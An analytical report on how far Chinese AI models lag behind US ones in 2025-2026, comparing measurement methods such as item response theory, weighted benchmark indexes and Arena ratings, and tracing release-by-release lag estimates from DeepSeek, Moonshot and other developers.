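The B300s would be about 7% of the compute that Pilz and Khan attribute to an average leading US developer. The 300,000 Ascends would be 70% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and those chips depend on foreign memory that is running out. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a cluster that large would have a failure about every nine minutes.

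Better software could reduce the number of chips needed, but it would not remove the shortage. Even at 45% utilization, the run would need about 200,000 910Cs. Huawei might be able to supply that many for one national project if other Chinese companies waited for theirs.

A developer would also need chips for experiments. If it made one such run a year at 30% utilization and divided its research compute between that run and experiments as MiniMax or OpenAI does, it would need between 330,000 and 780,000 910Cs working all year. Huawei is expected to make 430,000 of them in 2026 for all its customers.

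## How the lag is measured and why the measures disagree

Analysts estimate the lag by testing models, combining the results into a score, and finding when a US model first earned the same score. They disagree about how to do each step, so estimates for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, range from two months to about eight.

### Item response theory

Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both estimate the lag using item response theory, a method developed in educational testing to compare students who took different exams. A student who gets 50% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 70% on an easy exam, so the method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. Applied to AI, it treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

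In CAISI's version, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time if it is two units higher.

A computer program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Suppose three models have these scores:

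| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B | Not taken | 50% |
| Model C | 88% | 50% |

Model C's results show that the hard test is two units harder than the easy one. Model B, which scored 50% on the hard test, is therefore two units more able than Model A, which scored 50% on the easy one. Analysts need this kind of link to compare models over several years, because the tests that challenge new models are usually far too hard for old ones.

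CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses each model's overall score on a benchmark and adds a slope, which describes how sharply that benchmark separates models:

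expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%), which has a shallow slope, and by 47 points on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%), which has a steep one. A gap in percentage points therefore means little unless you know which test it comes from.

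### From points to months

The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the same score at the end of March, so V3.2's backward-looking lag was eight months.

That figure is imprecise, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the low end, OpenAI's o1 had passed V3.2 by December 2024, and the lag is almost a year. At the high end, V3.2 was about level with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the lag is seven and a half months.

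Analysts can also divide the gap in points by the usual pace of progress, but this can give a different answer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points and four months since January 2026. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. OpenAI needed about eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a step of similar size. The four-month figure is lower, probably because the best closed models had improved unusually fast just before.

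CAISI fits straight trend lines through the strongest US and Chinese models since o1. This smooths out the jumps between releases, but a few models at the end of a line can change its slope a lot.

A single score also hides differences between fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it was close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

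Item response theory works best with many test-takers. A school exam may have thousands, but CAISI's chart for V4 Pro used 35 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions. The tools that can handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread. Small differences in score therefore deserve little trust.

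### Indexes with fixed weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a weighted average. The version in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine benchmarks in four categories:

index = 0.25 × knowledge work + 0.25 × coding + 0.25 × science + 0.25 × general

Averaging scores is easier to understand than item response theory, but it treats every percentage point as equal. An improvement from 96% to 98% on a test halves a model's errors, while one from 50% to 52% barely reduces them. Item response theory would count the first improvement as about nine times as large, although on a short test two points may be luck.

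The gap also depends on which tests are in the index. Suppose a US model scores 95% on each of two easy tests and 60% on each of two hard ones, while a Chinese model scores 94% and 40%. Their averages are 10.5 points apart. Replacing the easy tests with two more hard ones, on which the models also score 60% and 40%, would widen the gap to 20 points without either model changing.

Artificial Analysis needs to replace tests because old ones stop separating the best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single set can cover the whole history. It uses a different set for each of three eras and gives the best model in each era a score of 100. This method compares models fairly within an era, but a ten-point gap doesn't mean the same thing in different eras.

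In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) made a similar point about the Artificial Analysis index. He estimated that the field changes which skills it tests every 12 to 18 months. A follower can catch up on coding tests while the leaders move on to accounting or law, which have fewer good tests.

### Preference votes and the 2.7% gap

Arena, a website, shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. The formula resembles item response theory, with a rival model in place of a task:

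chance that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^−((A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used these ratings to compare the two countries. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7% (Fortune, 2026).

Under the rating formula, a 39-point gap means users would prefer Claude's answer to Dola-Seed's about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure is meaningless because it comes from dividing 39 by Dola-Seed's rating of 1,464, and the zero point of that scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, users' preferences would be the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%.

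Older ratings give a rough estimate of the gap in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and trailed o1 by 0.4%, which puts o1 at about 1,406. Thirteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points. The top US rating therefore rose by roughly 7.5 points a month, and at that rate a 39-point gap equals about five months. This estimate uses only two dates, but it shows how a gap of under 3% can amount to almost half a year.

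Votes also provide little evidence of how well models do difficult work. Both models may answer an everyday question well, leaving users to choose on tone or layout. Few users can check a long proof or spot a hidden flaw in a program. Arena is a good measure of which chatbot people like, but it probably understates the gap at the frontier.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

*DeepSeek-V4* compares DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, with the leading US models on many benchmarks. It reports scores of 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. V4 Pro had the best rating in competitive programming, slightly above GPT-5.4. It did much worse on some tests, such as Apex, a very hard mathematics set, where it scored 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.9%.

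In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro's hacking skills on 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model did better on the short tasks.

Together with CAISI's test, these comparisons give very different lags for the same model:

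| Basis | Closest US models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as CAISI interprets them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate for reasoning | Slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3–6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's 20-hour simulated attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

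CAISI's evaluation, published on May 1, 2026, covered five fields and included two tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on directly. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside organizations may have seen.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
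|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
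| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | CAISI's overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

Three benchmarks account for most of V4 Pro's deficit. V4 Pro averaged 41% on CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of hacking challenges), PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. On those six alone, V4 Pro would appear level with Opus 4.6, which was released about two months earlier.

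These three benchmarks had a large effect on the overall result because of how they were weighted. CAISI gave each field equal weight and divided it equally among the field's benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each and software had two, so the three carried about half of the total weight, while the three mathematics tests shared a fifth.

The eight-month figure may still be right, because the best models scored above 90% on all three mathematics tests, which left those tests little room to show a difference. The harder benchmarks had more room, but the estimate depends heavily on whether they are a fair sample of what people want from AI.

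### Objections to CAISI's result

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) criticized all three benchmarks. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and used item response theory to estimate the full score. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert also noted that the gap between open and closed models on the ECI had been fairly steady since R1, at three to seven months.

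Developers can't train on private tests, which makes a good score more convincing, but outsiders can't check the tests for mistakes or an accidental bias toward US models. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help without revealing the tasks.

A second objection is that CAISI has a stake in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, and a long lag makes those controls look effective. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda and noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had described DeepSeek's models as worse than US ones in performance, cost and security, and as a possible risk to national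 security.

CAISI anticipated the charge that it had selected benchmarks for their results. It denied doing so and said it had committed to the whole set beforehand. If so, it couldn't have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, but an evaluator can still influence the outcome when designing the set, even unintentionally. One of CAISI's charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, beside another showing those DeepSeek had chosen. Readers who see only the charts could easily get an exaggerated impression of the gap, though CAISI published all nine scores.

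CAISI has since changed its set of benchmarks. The results it published for GLM-5.2 in July included a new hacking benchmark and left out ARC-AGI-2. Updating the tests is reasonable, but it means the lags in the two evaluations aren't strictly comparable.

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded US models that performed much worse than V4 Pro or charged much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, the closest match in its hacking tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as V4 Pro ($12.50 versus $0.28).

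CAISI's choice makes sense for a customer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality, but it is of little use to one deciding whether to leave an expensive US model. The cost figures don't affect the estimated lag, and a finding that a Chinese model is often cheaper seems unlikely to be propaganda.

Some evidence from outside the US government also points to a lag of more than a few months. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thought DeepSeek's own estimate was broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months and that the real lead might be longer. AISI's short tasks suggest a lag well below eight months, but its long attack suggests one close to eight months.

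### Tuning to public benchmarks

A developer can train a model on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, which raises its score above what its general ability would predict. If Chinese developers do this more than US ones, public benchmarks understate the lag.

Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he thinks it would be naive to credit their results mainly to this focus, since the models also work well in practice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so. Clark cofounded Anthropic, which competes directly with Moonshot.

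V4 Pro's results are consistent with tuning, because it did worst on unfamiliar tests. But those tests also measure different skills. PortBench requires a long stretch of programming, for instance, while most of the familiar tests consist of short questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, so secrecy alone can't explain the pattern. A better check would be to write new questions of the same type and difficulty as a public benchmark and see which models' scores fall most.

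US developers also train for popular tests. Cloutier and colleagues described this as a general habit among model makers, and Lambert noted that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent scores but was little used for agent work. Training for tests therefore distorts the measured lag only to the extent that one side does more of it.

### Weak setups and token limits

Evaluators can also overstate the lag by failing to get the best out of a Chinese model. CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, so it had probably installed the model correctly. Agent tests are more sensitive to setup because they depend on the harness, the program that gives the model tools and controls what it sees at each step.

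Results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that CAISI's setup hurt V4 Pro more than it hurt Opus 4.6. V4 Pro scored about seven points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's, while Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower. That five-point difference is not much larger than the margin of error. If the setup also lowered V4 Pro's PortBench score by five points, V4 Pro would still trail Opus 4.6 by 11 points after correcting for it.

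Scores also depend on the prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a prompt supplied by Z.ai raised its mathematics scores by 5–10%. An evaluator who didn't know about that prompt would have rated the model lower.

Token limits may also explain part of the difference. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted tokens" for each SWE-bench task:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input includes text that the model rereads at every step. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps. A model that used all 500 and reread an average of 60,000 tokens each time would have a total input of 30 million tokens. That would count as 600,000 weighted tokens, which is over CAISI's limit even without counting output. Such limits make the lag look too long if Chinese models need more steps or longer answers than US models, as DeepSeek said V3.2 does.

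AISI found no sign of this effect in hacking. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same US models as before. But AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it hadn't looked for the best way to run them.

Brand and Lambert argued that evaluators should run every model in the harness that suits it best. They noted that simple test setups make it look impossible for models to move a whole application to another language, although Bun, a JavaScript tool, had already moved from Zig to Rust in a million-line change. Better harnesses wouldn't necessarily shorten the lag, because Anthropic develops Claude together with its own harness, Claude Code, and its models might gain more than Chinese ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though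 K3 could score higher on their benchmarks. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

Evaluators may also give US models an advantage that the public doesn't get. In July, CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without the outer safeguards that block some requests. Testing without them is right for measuring capability, but it makes the measured lag longer than the one a customer with a legitimate security task would experience.

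Language may also bias the measures, because the Artificial Analysis index and most of the benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation are mainly in English. DeepSeek had people blindly compare answers to 30 professional tasks in Chinese, and V4 Pro won or tied against Opus 4.6 in 63% of the comparisons. DeepSeek designed that test, but a Chinese company choosing an office assistant might reasonably find no lag.

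### Models the public can't test

Published lags compare release dates, so they leave out the time that finished models wait for release:

true lag = public lag + US delay − Chinese delay

Cloutier and colleagues reported that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimated that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Mythos finished training. If the US model that V4 Pro matched came out 114 days after its training ended, and V4 Pro came out 30 days after its own, measuring from the end of training would lengthen CAISI's eight-month lag to almost 11 months.

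A steady delay before release makes every lag estimate too short by the same amount, so only a change in the delay would affect the trend. Labs were already holding models back at the time of GPT-4, which had a long wait before release, so the practice doesn't by itself prove that the true lag has been growing faster than the public one.

Even the public frontier can be hard to define. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4 Pro 44 points and Opus 4.8, the best model then available, 56. Fable 5 had 60 points but was temporarily unavailable. V4 Pro therefore trailed by 12 points if the frontier is what customers could use, and by 16 if it is what US developers could build.

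CAISI tested Mythos Preview despite its restricted release and found that the model's lead over the public GPT-5.5 varied widely by task. Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% on a test of writing working attacks, but only 80% to 78% on PortBench, and it scored below GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. For models that developers use only internally, outsiders usually can't learn the scores or when training ended.

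## Chinese and US releases compared, 2025 to late 2026

Evaluators disagree about how far Chinese releases lag behind US models, so the table below keeps each evaluator's results separate. Each cell gives the US model that a Chinese release matched and how long that US model had been out.

| Released | Chinese model | Epoch Capabilities Index | CAISI's tests | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
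| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1, 1.1 months | – | – |
| July 25, 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 | o3, 3.3 months | – | – |
| November 6, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | o3, 6.7 months | – | – |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | o3, 7.5 months | – | – |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5, 5.7 months | – | – |
| April 7, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5, 8.0 months | – | – |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 5.0 months | – | – |
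| April 24, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | GPT-5, about 8 months | – |
| June 16, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | – | GPT-5.2, about 6 months | – |
| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4–5.3 months | – | Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, 1.2–1.6 months |
| October 23, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | Claude Opus 5.5, 1–2 months |

The lags in the Epoch column run from the first US model that scored at least as high as the Chinese one. Most use Epoch AI's scores from May 2026. These lags are slightly too short because the US model usually scored a little higher. R1's lag, for example, could have been as long as four months. Both of K3's lags are scaling01's estimates.

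### Why the lag grew in late 2025

R1 followed o1 quickly, but Chinese developers took longer to match the next US models. The lag more than doubled because the best Chinese scores on the index hardly moved between July and December 2025. Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November, and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 in December.

Chinese developers weren't using much more compute per training run during this period. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3 took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train and V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, not much more than R1. Its guess for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about 16 times as much as V3.2. A lack of compute could explain why Chinese scores stalled in the second half of the year, but the size of the final run can't be the whole explanation, because scores had risen by about six points in the first half with similarly small runs.

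CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. K2 Thinking trailed US models most on agentic tasks. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5, which was released three months earlier. On a set of competition mathematics problems, K2 Thinking scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%. CAISI had found a similar pattern that September, when the best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, according to NIST.

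### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier of its index in that period was American. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of three months, or about seven points, behind the frontier. For the period since January 2026, the average is four months and eight points.

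The open-weight series is a poor substitute for a Chinese one. It includes American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored higher than Alibaba's best open-weight model in the summer of 2024, and it omits closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the four-month average is still some indication of China's recent position. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure from a Mozilla report.

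The increase from three to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds new results, so old scores change too. V3.2's score rose by almost two points between two versions of the index, enough to change a lag by more than a month at the usual pace of progress.

A developer may publish a model's weights days after releasing the model. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. It released K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised those weights by November 4. The lag for a company that wants to run the model on its own servers is therefore up to 12 days longer than the table shows.

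### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and said its coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic had released those models on April 16 and May 28, so Z.ai was in effect claiming a lag of three weeks to two months.

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found a longer lag. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Across all its tests, CAISI found a lag of about six months.

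That was about two months shorter than V4 Pro's lag, even though the two Chinese models had similar scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39% | 32% |
| PortBench | 42% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 75% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |

GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in hacking. A small overall improvement was enough to move the closest US model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. CAISI also changed its benchmarks, so the drop in the gap from eight months to six may not reflect much real catching up.

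Financial analysts saw faster progress. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, as GLM-5.2 took first place in a global ranking of agentic coding. Bloomberg's analysts thought US developers were using their plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese developers might accept slightly worse performance to save compute.

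### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 placed closer to the top of several rankings than any earlier Chinese model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and was the largest open-weight model at its release. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time" after new releases by Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article.

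Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In the company's own tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking or analysis of very long texts, and few involved difficult mathematics.

K3 was strongest at coding. It ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. It also matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently. This skill helps developers with few chips, because faster kernels let them run more experiments on the same hardware.

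Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 points in July, placing it third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score was between those of Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before K3. Interpolating between the two, scaling01 estimated a lag of about 1.5 months.

K3 also did well on a test that Moonshot could not have trained on. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private benchmark in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of input files. K3 met 51% of the grading criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This counts against the suspicion that K3 did well only on popular tests. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

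K3 was much weaker at advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. This helps explain why K3's lag is much longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 had used K3's 57 points on that index to predict an ECI score of 158.3, but the estimate fell to 155.5 after results from FrontierMath and other benchmarks were added. The 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of US progress at its long-run pace.

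The ECI estimate was still preliminary, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. K3 was about level with GPT-5.2 Pro at the low end, a lag of seven months, and level with GPT-5.5 at the high end, a lag of less than three months.

K3 also did worse in government hacking tests than in general rankings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5.

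### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Within months, newer US models had pushed K3 well down the rankings. Moonshot responded on October 23 with K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 and owes its gains to post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Moonshot made a large improvement in 14 weeks without pretraining a new model, but it needed more compute to do so.

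Artificial Analysis had meanwhile replaced some of its tests, and K3's score had dropped from 57 to 44. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the new model 55 points, 11 more than K3 on the same tests. K3's July score of 57 came from the earlier set of tests, so comparing it with K3.1 Pro's 55 would wrongly suggest that Moonshot's models had become slightly worse.

In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) compared the result with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. He noted that no open-weight model had come this close to the frontier on the index before. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so K3.1 Pro was one to two months behind on this measure.

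Most of the improvement was in work as an agent. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Benchmark | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics research) | 23% | 25% | 32% |

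K3.1 Pro overtook Opus 5.5 at operating business software but remained well behind on knowledge and physics. It also trailed in Moonshot's own tests of scientific computing, scoring 38% against 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

Results varied even within coding. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, three points more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes a test of engineering judgment, in which models have to choose designs and notice hidden risks. On that test, Sonnet 5.5 scored 51% and K3.1 Pro scored 17%. Another US model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 16%.

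Other Chinese developers were close behind Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. On Artificial Analysis's separate hacking index, K3.1 Pro scored 64% and the DeepSeek model scored 57%. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software before publishing its weights, so the 64% score may understate what Moonshot can build.

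### The US lead in November and December

US developers soon moved ahead again. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, a record ECI score of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

The Artificial Analysis index allows a rough estimate of where K3.1 Pro would stand on the ECI:

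1. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored two points less than K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Their ECI scores were 166 and 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That suggests an ECI score of at least 165 for K3.1 Pro.
2. K3's estimated ECI score was about three points lower than its Artificial Analysis score had implied. The same adjustment gives K3.1 Pro about 162.
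3. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, also scored 162. K3.1 Pro would therefore have been three and a half months behind at its release.

This estimate may understate the lag, because K3.1 Pro improved little at science and the ECI gives more weight to hard academic problems. If its ECI score were no higher than K3's, K3.1 Pro would have been eight and a half months behind. The true lag is probably between the two estimates. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a lag on another scale, the Progress Index, of 93 days, close to the lower estimate.

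Epoch AI had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169 by November, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 would have been about 171 on the earlier version. If K3.1 Pro scored 162, Fable 5.2's lead would therefore be about nine points rather than 12. If K3.1 Pro was no better than K3, the lead would be 15 or 16 points.

Chinese scores rose by about nine points in the seven and a half months from V3.2 to K3. At that pace, a Chinese model would match Fable 5.2 between June and November 2027, about 7 to 12 months after Fable 5.2's release.

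The gap also widened quickly on the Artificial Analysis index. EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader at its release and 11 to 12 points behind by December 4. Moonshot's previous gain of 11 points had taken 14 weeks. As a percentage of the leader's score, the gap rose from about 5% to 17% in six weeks. In early October, China Daily had reported a record low gap of around 3%. That figure comes from a different ranking, but the contrast shows that a record low in one month is weak evidence of how large the gap will be in the next.

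### How the lag changes between releases

When no new Chinese model appears, the lag grows by a month every month, because the US model that the best Chinese model matched keeps getting older. A better Chinese release shortens the lag immediately.

Epoch AI's scores show this pattern. The table gives the lag on the day of each major improvement and on the day before the next one:

| Date | Best Chinese model | US model it matched | Lag |
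|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2, new | o3 | 7.5 months |
| January 26, 2026 | V3.2 | o3 | 9.4 months |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, new | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| April 19, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | 8.4 months |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6, new | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| July 15, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.9 months |
| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3, new | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3 months |
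| October 22, 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.5 months |

The July 15 and October 22 figures are upper limits, because the table leaves out models that may have scored higher in the meantime. If GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, as CAISI found, the lag on July 15 was 7.1 months. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash may also have shortened the lag in September.

The lag fell from more than nine months on January 26 to less than six a day later. Published estimates tend to come out just after a major Chinese release, when interest is highest and the lag is lowest. A typical user of Chinese models experiences a longer lag, because with three months between major releases, the average lag is about a month and a half longer than the lag on release day.

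In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. That would be a long lag but not an unprecedented one, since V3.2 was nine months behind in January.

Nine months was probably too high an estimate of the lag on the day of the report, when K3.1 Pro was five weeks old and between 4.6 and 9.7 months behind on the ECI estimates above. It is plausible as a forecast, though. Even on the optimistic estimate, K3.1 Pro would be nine months behind by early April 2027 if no better Chinese model came out. Nine months is also well within the seven to 12 months that a Chinese model might need to match Fable 5.2.

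### Delays by US developers

The lag can also change because US developers slow down. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought a new capability to the public in mid-October, but GPT-6.2 Astra brought it in mid-November instead. If a Chinese model reaches the same level in mid-May 2027, its public lag will be six months instead of seven, and Chinese efficiency will not have caused the difference. The effect would disappear if Anthropic or Google had released an equally good model by mid-October.

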